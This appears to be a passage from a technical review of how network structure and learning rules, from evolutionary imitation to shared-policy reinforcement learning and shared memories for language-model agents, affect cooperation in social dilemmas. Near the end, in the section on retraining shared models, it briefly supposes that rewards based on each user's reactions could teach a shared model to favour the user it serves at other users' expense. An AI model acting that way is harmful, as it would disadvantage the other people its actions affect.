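| Possible phenotypes | ν = 0.1 | ν = 1 | ν = 3 | ν = 10 | ν = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.6 | 7.7 | 7.8 | 14.2 | 104 |
| 5 | 20.2 | 3.67 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 26.8 |
| Unlimited | 15.8 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.01 |

If phenotypes almost never mutate, nearly every agent has the same one, and the population is close to well-mixed. If phenotypes mutate very often and only a few exist, copies keep landing in groups made up mostly of unrelated agents. With five phenotypes, cooperation is easiest at intermediate mutation rates. With unlimited phenotypes, frequent mutation doesn't have this drawback, because two agents share a phenotype only if they inherited it from the same recent source. Such agents have few partners, but those partners nearly always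 use the same strategy as they do.

More strategy mutation makes cooperation harder in these examples. With five phenotypes and both scaled mutation rates at 1, the critical ratio rises from 3.67 to about 5.4.

### Sets and several layers

In the set model that Tarnita and colleagues published in 2009, agents belong to sets such as clubs or workplaces, and play with others in the same sets. An agent that copies another adopts both its strategy and its memberships, unless a mutation occurs.

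Chen and colleagues compare their formula with the one for sets. If every agent belongs to K of M sets, M and K affect the result only through the ratio M/K, which replaces the number of phenotypes. At the same mutation rates, ten sets with each agent in two of them therefore give the same critical ratio as five phenotypes, 3.67.

Under weak selection, adding a second layer of interactions doesn't change the condition on the first, even though fitness depends on payoffs from both. The condition on each layer depends on how many phenotypes are available there. If the second trait must be within one step of the first, as when someone's background limits which clubs they can join, only three phenotypes are available for a given first trait. With ν = 1 and rare strategy mutations, the critical ratio on the second layer is then 5, however many phenotypes exist in total.

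One could also merge the two layers and let agents play only if they match on both traits. Cooperation is then at least as easy as on either layer alone when both layers have the same payoffs. If a match on one trait is enough, cooperation is harder than on the layer with more phenotypes, because the groups are less exclusive.

Chen and colleagues' simulations with 50 agents closely matched the theory under weak selection, but the layers affected each other under stronger selection. At intermediate selection strengths, adding a second layer with the same prisoner's dilemma lowered cooperation.

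In each of these models, the interaction graph changes whenever an agent copies another, so the earlier result for agents that copy from everyone and keep their partners does not apply.

### Choi's groups

Choi's *Play locally, learn globally* is harder to reconcile with that result. It compares the four combinations of local or global play in a public goods game with local or global learning. Cooperation did best under local play and global learning. But agents in this model copy only a behavioral trait, not the partners of the agent they copy.

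In an earlier version of the paper, Choi describes agents who are matched to play and, independently, to learn from a cultural model. With global matching, partners or models come from the entire population. With local play, an agent keeps the same partners from one period to the next, and with local learning it picks its models from among those partners. Neither local play nor global learning was enough by itself to support high levels of cooperation.

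Choi explains the result by extending the Price equation, which splits the change in a trait's frequency into a part due to differences between groups and a part due to differences within them. A simple public goods game shows how this works. Let a cooperator pay c and create a total benefit b, which its group shares equally. If agents compare payoffs across the whole population, cooperators earn more on average than defectors when

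(b − c) × (variance between groups) > c × (average variance within groups)

The left side reflects the higher payoffs in groups with more cooperators, and the right side reflects the advantage of defectors over cooperators in the same group. If agents learn only from members of their own group, they never compare payoffs across groups, so the left side disappears and defectors always gain. If agents play with everyone, their group no longer affects their payoffs, so agents who learn globally find no payoff differences between groups.

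Suppose half the population cooperates and groups of ten form at random. Only a tenth of the total variance is then between groups, so b/c must exceed 10. This is Taylor's condition again, because a cooperator must get back its full cost. If half the variance were between groups, b/c would only need to exceed 2.

Cooperation therefore depends on what keeps groups different. Choi finds that local play and global learning together maintain a high variance between groups, so that most cooperators have mostly cooperators as partners. Under weak selection, copying from everyone can't maintain this variance by itself, because it makes partners no more alike than random agents. The variance must come from something the weak-selection result leaves out, most likely strong effects of payoff on learning. Members of a prosperous cooperative group would seldom find a higher earner to copy, so they would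 tend to keep their strategies, while members of poor groups would keep changing theirs.

Strong selection does not guarantee this, however, since learning from everyone eliminated cooperation at all but very low costs in Wu and Wang's simulations. Choi's earlier version also searched a large set of strategies with a genetic algorithm, which varies and selects them, so its agents were not limited to always cooperating or always defecting, as agents in the donation game models here are.

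Choi also finds that cooperation is more robust when some learning is local, because this limits how far defectors can exploit cooperative groups. Local learning probably has this effect because cooperators who copy a defector in their own group leave that defector with fewer cooperators to exploit. The defector's payoff then falls, so agents in other groups have less reason to copy it.

*Group-Level Imitation May Stabilize Cooperation* (2025) examines the opposite restriction in a public goods game that players can opt out of. Two otherwise identical populations share the same space, but agents imitate only members of their own population. Cooperation may also benefit from this restriction, which suggests that the best range for learning depends on the game and on how groups meet.

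### A test for any model

Models differ in whether, after an agent copies a strategy, its partners are more likely than chance to use the same one. In a simulation, one can check this by comparing the share of cooperators among cooperators' partners with the share among defectors' partners. If the two are equal, structure does not help cooperators in the donation game. When agents copy from everyone and keep their partners, those partners are no more likely than chance to share their strategy under weak selection. They can be more likely to share it when agents take over their role model's partners.

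Cooperation can pass the test and still not be favored. Taylor's females live among relatives but gain nothing from helping them, because their offspring compete with those relatives. Under birth-death updating, cooperators have more cooperating partners than chance would give them, but so do the defectors they compete with. When competition is local, "chance" must therefore mean the share of cooperators among the competitors' partners, not the share in the whole population.

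This complication disappears when every agent competes with every other. If all agents have the same number of partners, cooperators in the donation game earn more on average than defectors whenever b times the difference between the two shares exceeds c. If 60% of cooperators' partners cooperate but only 40% of defectors' partners do, the benefit must be more than five times the cost.

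## Agents that learn only from their own payoffs

In every model so far, an agent gets its strategy from another agent. The worker with four colleagues might instead copy nobody. If a month of doing favors leaves her worse off than she thinks reasonable, she stops, and if refusing them disappoints her too, she starts again. Her colleagues still affect what she earns, so she is connected to them on the interaction graph. But nobody else's behavior replaces hers, so the replacement graph has no edges.

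### Staying when satisfied, switching when not

The simplest models of this kind of self-learning are aspiration dynamics. Each agent has an aspiration level, which is the payoff it considers good enough. At each step, one random agent compares its payoff with this level. It tends to keep its strategy if the payoff is higher and to switch if it is lower. In the version that Du, Wu and colleagues (2014) use in *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations*, the probability of switching is

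1/(1 + e^(−ω(α − π)))

where π is the agent's payoff and α its aspiration level. The selection intensity ω measures how much payoffs matter, as w does in the fitness formula. An agent that earns exactly what it aspires to switches half the time. If ω is zero, every agent switches half the time whatever it earns. If ω is very large, agents always switch when they fall short and never otherwise.

This example returns to the border between cooperators and defectors on a ring, with b = 5, c = 1 and an aspiration level of 2 for every agent. Each agent's payoff is now the average over its two neighbors.

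| Agent | Neighbors | Payoff | Switches (ω = 0.1) | Switches (ω = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2 | Two cooperators | 4 | 45.0% | 11.9% |
| C1 | One of each | 1.5 | 51.2% | 62.2% |
| D1 | One of each | 2.5 | 48.8% | 37.8% |
| D2 | Two defectors | 0 | 55.0% | 88.1% |

Suppose D1 is the agent that revises its strategy. Under death-birth updating, C1 and D2 would compete for its place, but here their payoffs don't affect D1's choice. D1 earned slightly more than it aspires to, so with ω = 0.1 it switches with probability 48.8%. D2 earned nothing, so it is more likely than D1 to start cooperating, even though it has no cooperating neighbor.

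Either strategy can reappear at any time, so neither takes over permanently. The test for cooperation in these models is therefore whether cooperators make up more than half the population on average over a long time, rather than their fixation probability.

### Why the network drops out

Under weak selection, cooperators are the majority if

R + S > T + P

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations*, proved this for every network, with any edge weights, as long as each agent has at least one partner and none plays with itself. The proof also holds when agents differ in their aspiration levels and switching formulas, provided that a higher payoff always makes switching less likely. Earlier proofs covered only networks where every agent has the same number of neighbors.

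The condition is the same everywhere because self-learners don't form clusters. Under death-birth updating, clusters form because neighbors copy each other. If payoffs had no effect, each self-learner would switch strategies at random, independently of its neighbors, and in the long run would be equally likely to cooperate or defect. On average, half of any agent's partners would cooperate, so a cooperator would earn (R + S)/2 and a defector (T + P)/2. Weak selection makes each agent slightly more likely to use the strategy with the higher average payoff.

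In the donation game, R + S is b − 2c and T + P is b. The benefit b cancels when the two sums are compared, so cooperators are a minority however large b/c is. The same is true in every prisoner's dilemma, because T > R and P > S. The structure coefficient σ is exactly 1, slightly higher than when agents copy from everyone, so spite does not succeed either.

But the minority can be large. In the donation game, if payoffs are averages and agents use the switching formula above, Zhou and colleagues' formulas give a long-run share of cooperators of about 1/2 − ωc/8 on any network. With c = 1 and ω = 0.1, that is 48.75%. The share is this high mainly because agents that barely respond to their payoffs cooperate about half the time. In other games, such as the snowdrift game with b/c above 1.5, cooperators are the majority even without network effects.

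Zhou and colleagues checked the condition in simulations with 1,000 agents that had six neighbors on average. They set S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1 and varied R, so cooperators should become the majority when R exceeds 6. The simulations matched this prediction on random, regular and scale-free networks, each with three ways of weighting the edges. But when R is above 6, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because an agent earns more by cooperating with a cooperator than by defecting against it.

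They also calculated this threshold for all 112 connected networks of six agents. Under self-learning, the threshold stayed the same even when every agent had a different switching formula, whereas under imitation it could change when just one agent's formula differed from the rest.

In a prisoner's dilemma, agents with aspirations are more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbors do. Zhou and colleagues find this consistent with experiments on human players. They consider self-evaluation a good candidate for explaining how people change strategies, but say it still needs testing.

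### When defectors expect more

Cooperators can become the majority in a prisoner's dilemma if aspirations depend on strategy. Write α_C for the aspiration level of cooperators and α_D for that of defectors. Zhou and colleagues' condition is then

R + S > T + P − 2(α_D − α_C)

For the donation game, this simplifies to α_D − α_C > c. Under weak selection, a defector earns c more on average than a cooperator. If its aspiration is higher by more than c, it is less satisfied than a cooperator and switches more often. With b = 5 and c = 1, cooperators earn 1.5 on average and defectors 2.5. If cooperators aspire to 1.5 and defectors to 3, cooperators meet their aspiration on average, while defectors fall short by 0.5.

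The model assumes this difference in aspirations without explaining it, though perhaps agents that exploit others get used to high payoffs. The network still has no effect, because the difference must exceed c both on a ring and in a well-mixed population. *Aspiration can promote cooperation in well mixed populations* reports a similar threshold for a hybrid rule in which dissatisfied agents copy successful neighbors.

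### Stronger selection and larger groups

When payoffs matter more, an agent's strategy comes to depend on its neighbors' strategies. With ω = 1 in the ring example, a cooperator between two cooperators switches 12% of the time, while one at the border switches 62%. To describe large regular networks at any strength of selection, *Simple property of heterogeneous aspiration dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2018) needs an additional equation for how often neighbors share a strategy.

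The network can then affect how much agents cooperate. Suppose b = 5, c = 1, ω = 1 and every agent aspires to a payoff of 1, with one agent revising its strategy at a time. The switching formula gives 38.5% cooperation in isolated pairs and 36.0% in a large well-mixed population. Cooperation is higher in the pairs because two paired defectors are both dissatisfied, so one of them soon switches. Network reciprocity can't explain the difference, because cooperators in the pairs have a cooperating partner less often than defectors do (27% of the time versus 45%).

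The learning rule can also change the outcome in well-mixed populations, which have no network. Du and colleagues studied groups of several players in such populations. Which strategy is favored depends on how the payoffs of cooperators and defectors compare for each possible number of cooperators among the other players. These comparisons count equally under imitation. Self-learning weights each one by how often that number of cooperators would occur if the other players each chose whether to cooperate by tossing a coin, so evenly mixed groups matter more.

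For example, suppose three players each receive B if at least two of them pay a cost c. Paying changes the result only if exactly one of the other two pays. This case has a weight of one third under imitation and one half under self-learning. Imitation therefore favors contributors if B is above 3c, while self-learning favors them if B is above 2c. So a difference in behavior between self-learners and imitators on the same network need not be due to the network.

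### Q-learners on a lattice

Reinforcement learners also adjust their behavior to their own payoffs, but many of them learn which action to take in which situation. Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, simulated such agents on a grid of 50 by 50. Under Q-learning, each agent keeps a table that estimates the long-run value of cooperating and defecting in each situation. Here, the situation is how many of the agent's neighbors cooperated in the previous round. The agent picks the action with the higher estimate, except that 1% of the time it acts at random. It then moves the estimate for that action a tenth of the way toward

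average payoff + 0.9 × best estimate for the new situation

The number 0.9 is the discount factor, which determines how much the agent values future payoffs.

Ku and colleagues used a donation game in which two cooperators each got 1, two defectors each got 0, and a defector who met a cooperator got 1.1 while the cooperator got −0.1. The benefit (b = 1.1) was therefore 11 times the cost (c = 0.1). They gave agents between 1 and 12 neighbors and ran each version 50 times for 2 million rounds.

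Cooperation was highest when agents had three neighbors. These agents cooperated for about 6 rounds at a time and defected for about 15, which suggests they cooperated in very roughly 30% of rounds. With one neighbor, agents cooperated almost only when they acted at random. With twelve, they typically cooperated for a single round before defecting again.

On scale-free networks, agents with four neighbors cooperated most and hubs almost never did. Imitation usually produces the opposite pattern, but here no agent copies a hub. A hub with 50 neighbors must also learn about 51 situations, most of which it rarely encounters.

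Ku and colleagues conclude that cooperation in their model neither requires nor produces obvious spatial patterns. A calculation that ignores the agents' positions reproduces the rise and fall in cooperation as the number of neighbors grows. However, it takes the agents' preferences from the lattice simulations, so it can't show how agents would have learned without the lattice. It also fits less well for two to four neighbors, because neighbors' strategies are correlated there. Cooperation peaks in this range, so the lattice may still contribute to cooperation. Simulating the same agents with new random partners every round would test this more directly.

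Cooperation became negligible for any number of neighbors when the discount factor was 0.7 or lower. Cooperating lowers an agent's immediate payoff by 0.1 whatever its neighbors do, so it is worthwhile only if it leads to higher payoffs later. A payoff of 1 in every future round is worth 9 now with a discount factor of 0.9, but only 2.33 with a discount factor of 0.7.

An agent can expect such later payoffs if its neighbors respond to what it does. In the simulations, agents were more likely to prefer cooperation when more of their neighbors had just cooperated. *Evolution of cooperation in a bimodal mixture of conditional cooperators* (2025) also describes Q-learners as often flexible conditional cooperators. Conditional cooperation is a form of reciprocity, like tit-for-tat, and requires partners to meet again but not to copy each other's strategies.

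The need for a response may also help explain why cooperation failed with one neighbor. Ku and colleagues write that each player on the lattice selects its own neighbors. If these links don't have to be mutual, an agent with one neighbor has only a one in four chance that this neighbor observes it in return. With three neighbors, the chance is three in four for each. Some of the rise in cooperation would then come from more mutual links rather than from more information, which is the explanation Ku and colleagues suggest. This can't explain the similar rise on scale-free networks if links there are mutual, as is usual.

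Q-learners in another lattice model also cooperated more when empty sites left them with fewer neighbors (*Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Some of the increase may come from isolated agents, who lose nothing by cooperating. Cooperation stayed above zero as the temptation to defect grew, even on a full lattice.

### Sparse and dense networks

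*The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) gives better evidence that a network can affect agents that learn alone. Each of the 32 agents had its own neural network, trained only on that agent's games. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma with b/c = 5 against randomly chosen neighbors and could see their opponent's last action. Son and colleagues generated 300 graphs of three types, ran 100,000 rounds, and measured how often both players defected in the last 100.

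In one type of graph, every pair of agents had the same probability of being linked. When this probability was above 0.2, or about six neighbors per agent, most runs ended with every agent defecting. Mutual defection was less common on sparse graphs. At a probability of 1, every agent can meet every other, so the densest graphs are close to a well-mixed control.

Reciprocity could explain this. An agent with four neighbors plays the same one again after four games on average, while an agent with 31 neighbors does so after 31. On a sparse graph, an agent that treats a partner well is therefore more likely to benefit from that partner's response.

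The second type of graph is harder to explain this way. Son and colleagues started with four neighbors per agent and then rewired some links at random, which kept the average at four. More rewiring led to more mutual defection. Both players defected in less than 60% of games when the average path between two agents was longer than 3.5 steps, but the rate could exceed 90% when the average path was shorter than 3 steps. Rewiring shortens paths, but it also breaks up close-knit neighborhoods and gives agents unequal numbers of neighbors, and any of these changes could be responsible. Rates of mutual defection also can't show whether cooperators had more cooperating partners than defectors did, as network reciprocity would require.

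In another experiment, Son and colleagues kept the graph complete but let agents choose their partners. When agents knew their opponent's identity but saw only its last action, fewer than 30% of games ended in mutual cooperation. When they saw its last five or ten actions, more than 50% did. The graph was the same in both cases, so the difference came from memory. Son and colleagues explain that knowing opponents' identities helps defectors find unconditional cooperators and avoid agents that retaliate.

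Under weak selection, network reciprocity disappears both when agents copy everyone and when they copy no one, because in both cases partners are no more alike than randomly chosen agents. When agents copy everyone, a cooperator's strategy spreads to agents the cooperator may never meet, and when they copy no one, it doesn't spread at all. But agents that remember past actions can cooperate with partners whose strategies differ from their own, and the network still affects how soon they meet the same partner again.

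## What AI agents share when they learn from pooled experience

"Pooled learning" covers several procedures. A company with thousands of AI agents might collect records of what they did, the parameters they learned, or short written notes, and it might pass these on to all the agents or only to some. Passing them on to all seems to create a population in which everyone copies everyone.

A learning procedure has a replacement graph only if agents use different strategies and one agent's strategy can replace another's. Payoffs must also affect which strategies spread, or the graph gives cooperation no advantage. Several common forms of pooled learning don't meet these conditions.

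### One policy for every agent

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In a neural network, the policy depends on numbers called weights, which training adjusts. The simplest form of pooled learning gives every agent the same weights and trains those weights on data from all the agents.

Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained 900 agents this way on a 30 by 30 grid. At each step, every agent played a prisoner's dilemma with its four nearest neighbors, and one network chose all 900 actions. Each agent's record of the step (what it observed, did and earned, and what it observed next) went into a shared store that held up to 90,000 records, or about 100 steps. Each update to the network's weights used 256 records drawn at random from the store.

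The interaction graph here is a grid, and all 900 agents on it run the same policy, so any change to the policy reaches every agent at once. This differs from a replacement graph with an edge between every pair of agents, where agents can copy strategies that differ from their own. Two agents here may act differently because they observe different neighbors, or because the policy leaves some choices to chance, but their strategy is the same. A lone cooperative strategy can't appear among 899 others and spread, so there is no fixation probability to calculate.

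Agents that share a network can still follow different strategies if each agent's observations include a signal that identifies it, as Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020) explain in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Agent 17 could then learn to cooperate while agent 18 learns to defect. Training still doesn't replace agent 18's strategy with agent 17's, although sharing weights may make the two more alike.

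Developers can also share weights within groups of agents. *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues, 2021) groups agents by their abilities and goals, because sharing among all agents can make learning worse. Weng and Lee instead divided their agents at random into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. That population contains ten policies, none of which can replace another, so it resembles ten self-learners that each act through 90 agents.

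### Whose payoff the learner counts

Whether a shared policy learns to cooperate depends on credit assignment, the rule for which payoff training attaches to each action. In the donation game, changing this rule can reverse the result even when the agents, the network and what they share stay the same.

Suppose the shared policy cooperates with probability p in every encounter, whatever the partner did before. Policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms, estimate the gradient, which is the rate at which the credited payoff changes with p. They then move p in the direction that increases that payoff.

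If training credits each agent with its own payoff, it compares the agent's two actions while its partners stay the same. A partner cooperates with probability p, so cooperating earns bp − c on average and defecting earns bp. The gradient is

(bp − c) − bp = −c

Cooperating earns less than defecting for every p, so p falls until all agents defect. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) derives the same rule for agents that learn separately: cooperation becomes more likely when it earns more than defection and less likely when it earns less. Pooling adds up many such updates, all in the same direction.

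If training instead credits every action with the average payoff of the whole population, what counts is bp − cp, or (b − c)p. The gradient is then

b − c

This is always positive, so all agents learn to cooperate.

With b = 5, c = 1 and p = 0.5, the average payoff per encounter is 2. Own-payoff credit lowers both p and the average payoff to 0, while average-payoff credit raises p to 1 and the average payoff to 4. A higher p makes everybody's partners more generous, but own-payoff credit leaves out this benefit because a generous partner adds the same amount to the payoffs from cooperating and defecting, which cancels when training compares them.

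Neither gradient depends on the interaction graph, because any partner cooperates with probability p, independently of what the agent does, whether the graph is a ring, a star or complete. If agents add up their payoffs over several partners, both gradients are multiplied by the average number of partners, but their signs stay the same.

### How this differs from a well-mixed population

With own-payoff credit, a shared policy changes in the same direction as a large well-mixed population. In the replicator equation, cooperators become more common when they earn more than defectors, and p rises under the same condition. But p is the probability that the shared policy cooperates, whereas the replicator equation describes the share of agents with a cooperative strategy.

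In a small population of 100 well-mixed agents, a defector's lead over a cooperator is c + b/99, but with a shared policy it is exactly c. Agents therefore gain nothing from spite, as with self-learners under weak selection.

The difference between a shared policy and separate strategies matters much more when agents are credited with the population's average payoff instead of their own. In the earlier game, two agents that join a project get 5 each, an agent that joins alone gets 0, and one that works alone gets 2. Suppose a shared policy joins with probability p = 0.3. Joining then earns 1.5 on average and working alone earns 2, so crediting agents with their own payoffs makes joining less likely until everyone works alone. The population's average payoff is 5p² + 2(1 − p), which rises with p when p is above 0.2, so crediting the average would lead the same policy to join every time. Agents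 with separate strategies that copy higher earners can't make this change, because each compares individual payoffs.

These calculations assume a policy that ignores the past. Weng and Lee trained a policy that uses the last actions of the agent and its four neighbors, so cooperating now can change what the neighbors do next. The immediate loss of c therefore no longer determines the result by itself, and cooperation survived in some of their simulations even with own-payoff credit.

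### Team rewards and noisy credit

*Achieving Collective Welfare in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Suggestion Sharing* (2024) notes that many methods for cooperative agents assume the team's reward is split evenly, and contrasts this with settings where agents have individual rewards that may conflict. Many cooperative AI systems don't face a social dilemma during training, because their developers gave every agent an equal share of the team's reward.

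However, the population average is a noisy measure for crediting an agent's choice. Suppose 1,000 agents have four partners each, and b = 5, c = 1 and p = 0.5. If each agent makes one choice for all four partners, cooperating raises the population's total payoff by 16 and its average by 0.016. Random variation in the other agents' choices typically moves the average by about 0.25, roughly 16 times as much. Crediting an agent with its own payoff plus the benefits it gives its partners would favor the same choice with much less noise.

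Teams lie between individual and population-wide credit. *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (2022) uses an iterated prisoner's dilemma in which agents learn from their team's reward, whether they meet a teammate or an outsider. The effect of such a reward in the donation game is easy to calculate. If an agent has h partners and t of them are on its team, cooperating with all of them costs the team ch and brings it bt. The gradient is positive if

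b/c > h/t

If an agent has four partners and two are teammates, the benefit must be more than twice the cost to favor helping. If all four are outsiders, no benefit is large enough. Under team credit, the interaction graph matters even if every agent runs the same policy, because it determines how much of an agent's help goes to teammates. This effect isn't network reciprocity, because it doesn't depend on who copies whom.

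The agents in the 2022 model could see which team their partner belonged to. In single encounters, such agents should learn to help teammates, where the gradient is b − c, and refuse to help outsiders, where it is −c.

### Separate policies trained on shared experience

Agents can pool their experience and still keep their own policies. *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht, 2020) introduced a method in which each agent trains on its own actions and those of every other agent. Each action is credited with the payoff of the agent that took it.

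Another agent's record can be misleading because it comes from a different policy. The method corrects for this by weighting each recorded action by the probability that the learning agent would have taken it, divided by the probability that the acting agent would. Suppose an agent that cooperates 20% of the time learns from one that cooperates 80% of the time. Each record of cooperation gets a weight of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and each record of defection gets 0.8/0.2, or 4, so a defection counts 16 times as much as an act of cooperation.

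To help agents find rare rewards faster, Christianos and colleagues had them learn from pooled experience while keeping separate policies. In their hardest simulated warehouse task, where robots are rewarded only when they deliver a shelf, final returns were about 70% higher than when agents learned separately and about 160% higher than when they shared one policy. So agents can benefit from shared experience without all following the same policy. However, the method assumes that what helps one agent is also useful for the others to learn.

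The donation game meets this assumption. If every agent tries both actions and its partners don't respond, each agent's corrected records give the gradient −c. An agent that learns from 100 agents adds up 100 updates toward defection, so sharing experience only makes it learn to defect faster.

Learning from an agent's records is different from copying the agent. Take an agent that cooperates 90% of the time and has four partners who always cooperate. With b = 5 and c = 1, it earns 16.4 on average, which may be more than anyone else in the population. An imitator would copy its strategy and become a frequent cooperator. An agent that studies its records would find that cooperating earned 16 and defecting earned 20, and would learn to defect. The imitator credits the strategy with payoffs that come from having cooperative partners, and network reciprocity depends on this.

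The contrast depends on records of both actions. If the successful agent never defected, no weighting of the records can show what it would have earned by defecting. Its high payoffs may then count in favor of cooperation, much as they do under imitation.

Shared experience therefore has no replacement graph. A graph of who receives whose records would link every agent to every other, but agents would receive evidence about actions through it rather than strategies to copy.

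### Copying the weights of better agents

Population-based training comes closest to the evolutionary models. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced it to improve a group of networks and their hyperparameters, the settings that control how a network learns, within a single training run. Each member of the population repeats the following steps:

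1. It trains on its own for a while.
2. It measures its performance, for example as its average reward over the last ten episodes.
3. If it performs poorly compared with others, it replaces its weights and hyperparameters with those of a better member.
4. After copying, it changes the hyperparameters slightly, for example by multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2, and continues training.

In one version, a member picks another at random from the whole population and copies it if the other's reward is higher by a statistically significant amount. In a second version, each member in the bottom 20% copies a random member of the top 20%.

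Here there is a replacement graph, and it is complete, because every member's weights are available to every other member. Jaderberg and colleagues draw family trees of the copying, which show the final population descending from a few of the original networks. The members don't need a central learner, only access to each other's scores, weights and hyperparameters.

In their experiments, each member worked on its own copy of a task, such as an Atari game, so the population had no interaction graph. Suppose a developer placed the members on such a graph and made them play the donation game. A member that copied another's weights would normally keep its own place and partners. If selection were weak, the earlier exact result would apply and the interaction graph would not help cooperation. But replacing the bottom fifth of members is strong selection, which that result does not cover. Members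 also train between copying events, and if they learn from their own payoffs, this training pushes them toward defection.

Whether cooperation spreads also depends on what members copy. Jaderberg and colleagues tested a version in which members copied only hyperparameters and each network kept its own weights. Because hyperparameters affect how a network learns but don't carry over its learned behavior, cooperative strategies can't spread by copying in this version. If members could copy weights only from their partners, the interaction and replacement graphs would be the same, and cooperators could benefit from clustering under a suitable update rule.

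### Averaging and exchange between neighbors

Companies often can't gather raw data because it is private or too large to send. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated learning, which leaves the data on phones and similar devices. Each device trains a copy of the shared model on its own data and sends only the resulting update to a server. The server averages the updates into one model, which the devices use in the next round.

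Averaging blends strategies instead of letting one replace another. Suppose one agent out of 100 always cooperates and the others always defect. Under copying, each agent still uses one of the two strategies, and the cooperative one may spread or disappear. If the agents average their cooperation probabilities, all 100 end up cooperating 1% of the time. Averaging network weights is less simple, but it also produces one blended model. Payoffs affect the result only through the updates that each agent computes. If each agent computes its update from its own payoff, every update lowers cooperation in the donation game, and so does their average.

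Devices can also learn from each other without a server. In *Decentralized Federated Learning* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2021), devices alternate between several rounds of local training and several rounds of exchange with other devices. More exchange makes their models more similar but requires more communication.

If agents average only with their neighbors on a communication network, nearby agents become similar. On a ring where each agent averages equally with both neighbors, a full cooperator among defectors drops to one third, and each of its neighbors rises to one third. If the agents also play on this ring, partners are more alike than randomly chosen agents. This assortment could help cooperation in an evolutionary model, but it doesn't here, because high earners have no more influence on the average than low earners. Each agent's own learning lowers its cooperation at the same rate,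 and averaging with neighbors only evens out the differences between agents.

Agents can also exchange policies based on payoffs. In *Networked Communication for Decentralised Agents in Mean-Field Games* (2023), Benjamin and Abate let agents do this over a communication network while they learn. They prove that these agents need an amount of experience between what central learning and fully independent learning need. *Networked Communication for Mean-Field Games with Function Approximation and Empirical Mean-Field Estimation* (2024) reports that networked agents often learned faster than central ones. The central version gave everyone the updates of one arbitrary agent, good or bad, while the networked agents were more selective about which updates they adopted.

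When agents copy their neighbors' policies and favor the better ones, the communication network is a replacement graph, and it can be sparse. *Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control* (2025) extends the approach to cooperative tasks and finds that adopting neighbors' policies helps even when agents should behave differently. But in mean-field models, an agent's payoff depends on the distribution of the whole population instead of on a few partners, so agents copy locally while playing with everyone. Under weak selection, that arrangement gave cooperators no advantage on a ring.

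### Language-model agents with a common model

Agents built on large language models can share weights, written memories, skills, or all three. Many start from the same base model, which a developer trains once and then runs in many copies, so they behave alike even before they have learned anything from each other.

Some developers also retrain the shared model on data from its use. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, says each cycle of retraining its Composer model takes about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from users' interactions with the current version, turns them into reward signals, adjusts all the model's weights, and releases the new version if it isn't worse. Cursor also trains Tab, a model that suggests the next edit, using data on which suggestions users accept or reject. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and users receive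 new versions throughout the day.

This is a shared policy on a very large scale, so it has no replacement graph. Its rewards come from individual users' reactions, which resembles own-payoff credit. That is harmless if an edit affects only the user who requested it. If agents for different users had to deal with each other, the same credit could teach the shared model to help whichever user it is serving at the others' expense.

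### Shared memories

A written memory lets an agent keep what it learns without changing its weights. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memory stores made of ordinary files, which several agents can use with different permissions. For example, all agents in an organization might have read-only access to one store, while each user's agents could read and write a separate store. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a session can have up to eight stores, and developers can attach the same reference material to many sessions.

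These permissions help determine who can learn from whom. A store that everyone can read and write connects all agents, while a team's or user's store connects only the agents of that team or user. If only a developer can write to the common store, agents learn from the developer and not from each other. Developers could also give a common store to the agents that interact most, which would make the interaction graph overlap with the paths along which lessons travel.

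*Anthropic's New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced dreaming, a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and memory stores, looks for patterns such as recurring mistakes, and rewrites the memory. Developers can check the changes before they take effect. Because dreaming can combine lessons from several agents, it may merge two agents' notes into advice that neither agent wrote, which is closer to averaging than to copying.

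Agents can pool some of their knowledge without pooling all of it. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents ShareMem, a memory for agents that serve different users. Procedures go into a common pool, while each user's preferences stay in that user's memory. For each task, an agent retrieves up to five procedures in total from its own experience and the common pool.

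Hu and colleagues tested ShareMem with four language models. In a web navigation test, ShareMem raised the share of correct steps by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points over memory that kept each user's experience separate. Sharing helped most when an agent had little relevant experience of its own. In both tests that involved preferences, a version that also showed agents other users' preferences had lower average success than ShareMem with every model.

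Whether a strategy counts as a procedure or a preference matters for cooperation. Every agent may receive a note on how to file a request, because that is a procedure. But a note on how much effort to spend helping another user's agent could count as a preference and stay local. Agents may then pool nearly everything they know about their work and still differ in how they treat their partners.

The amount of pooling can also vary by task, since shared notes are more useful where agents have little experience of their own. The earlier formula for partly pooled copying therefore doesn't apply directly, because it requires a fixed share m and strategies that spread by payoff.

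### Shared skills

A skill is a reusable set of instructions, sometimes with code, for a recurring task. *SkillBrew* (2026) traces the use of skills in language-model agents to Voyager, a 2023 system that built up a library of programs for playing Minecraft, and notes that Anthropic standardized the format for skills in 2025.

More recent systems improve a common library from everybody's use. In Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillClaw*, eight simulated users worked with agents over six days. Each night, the system did the following:

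1. It gathered the day's sessions from all users and grouped them by the skills the agents had used.
2. A language-model agent compared successful and failed sessions, then revised a skill, wrote a new one or left things as they were.
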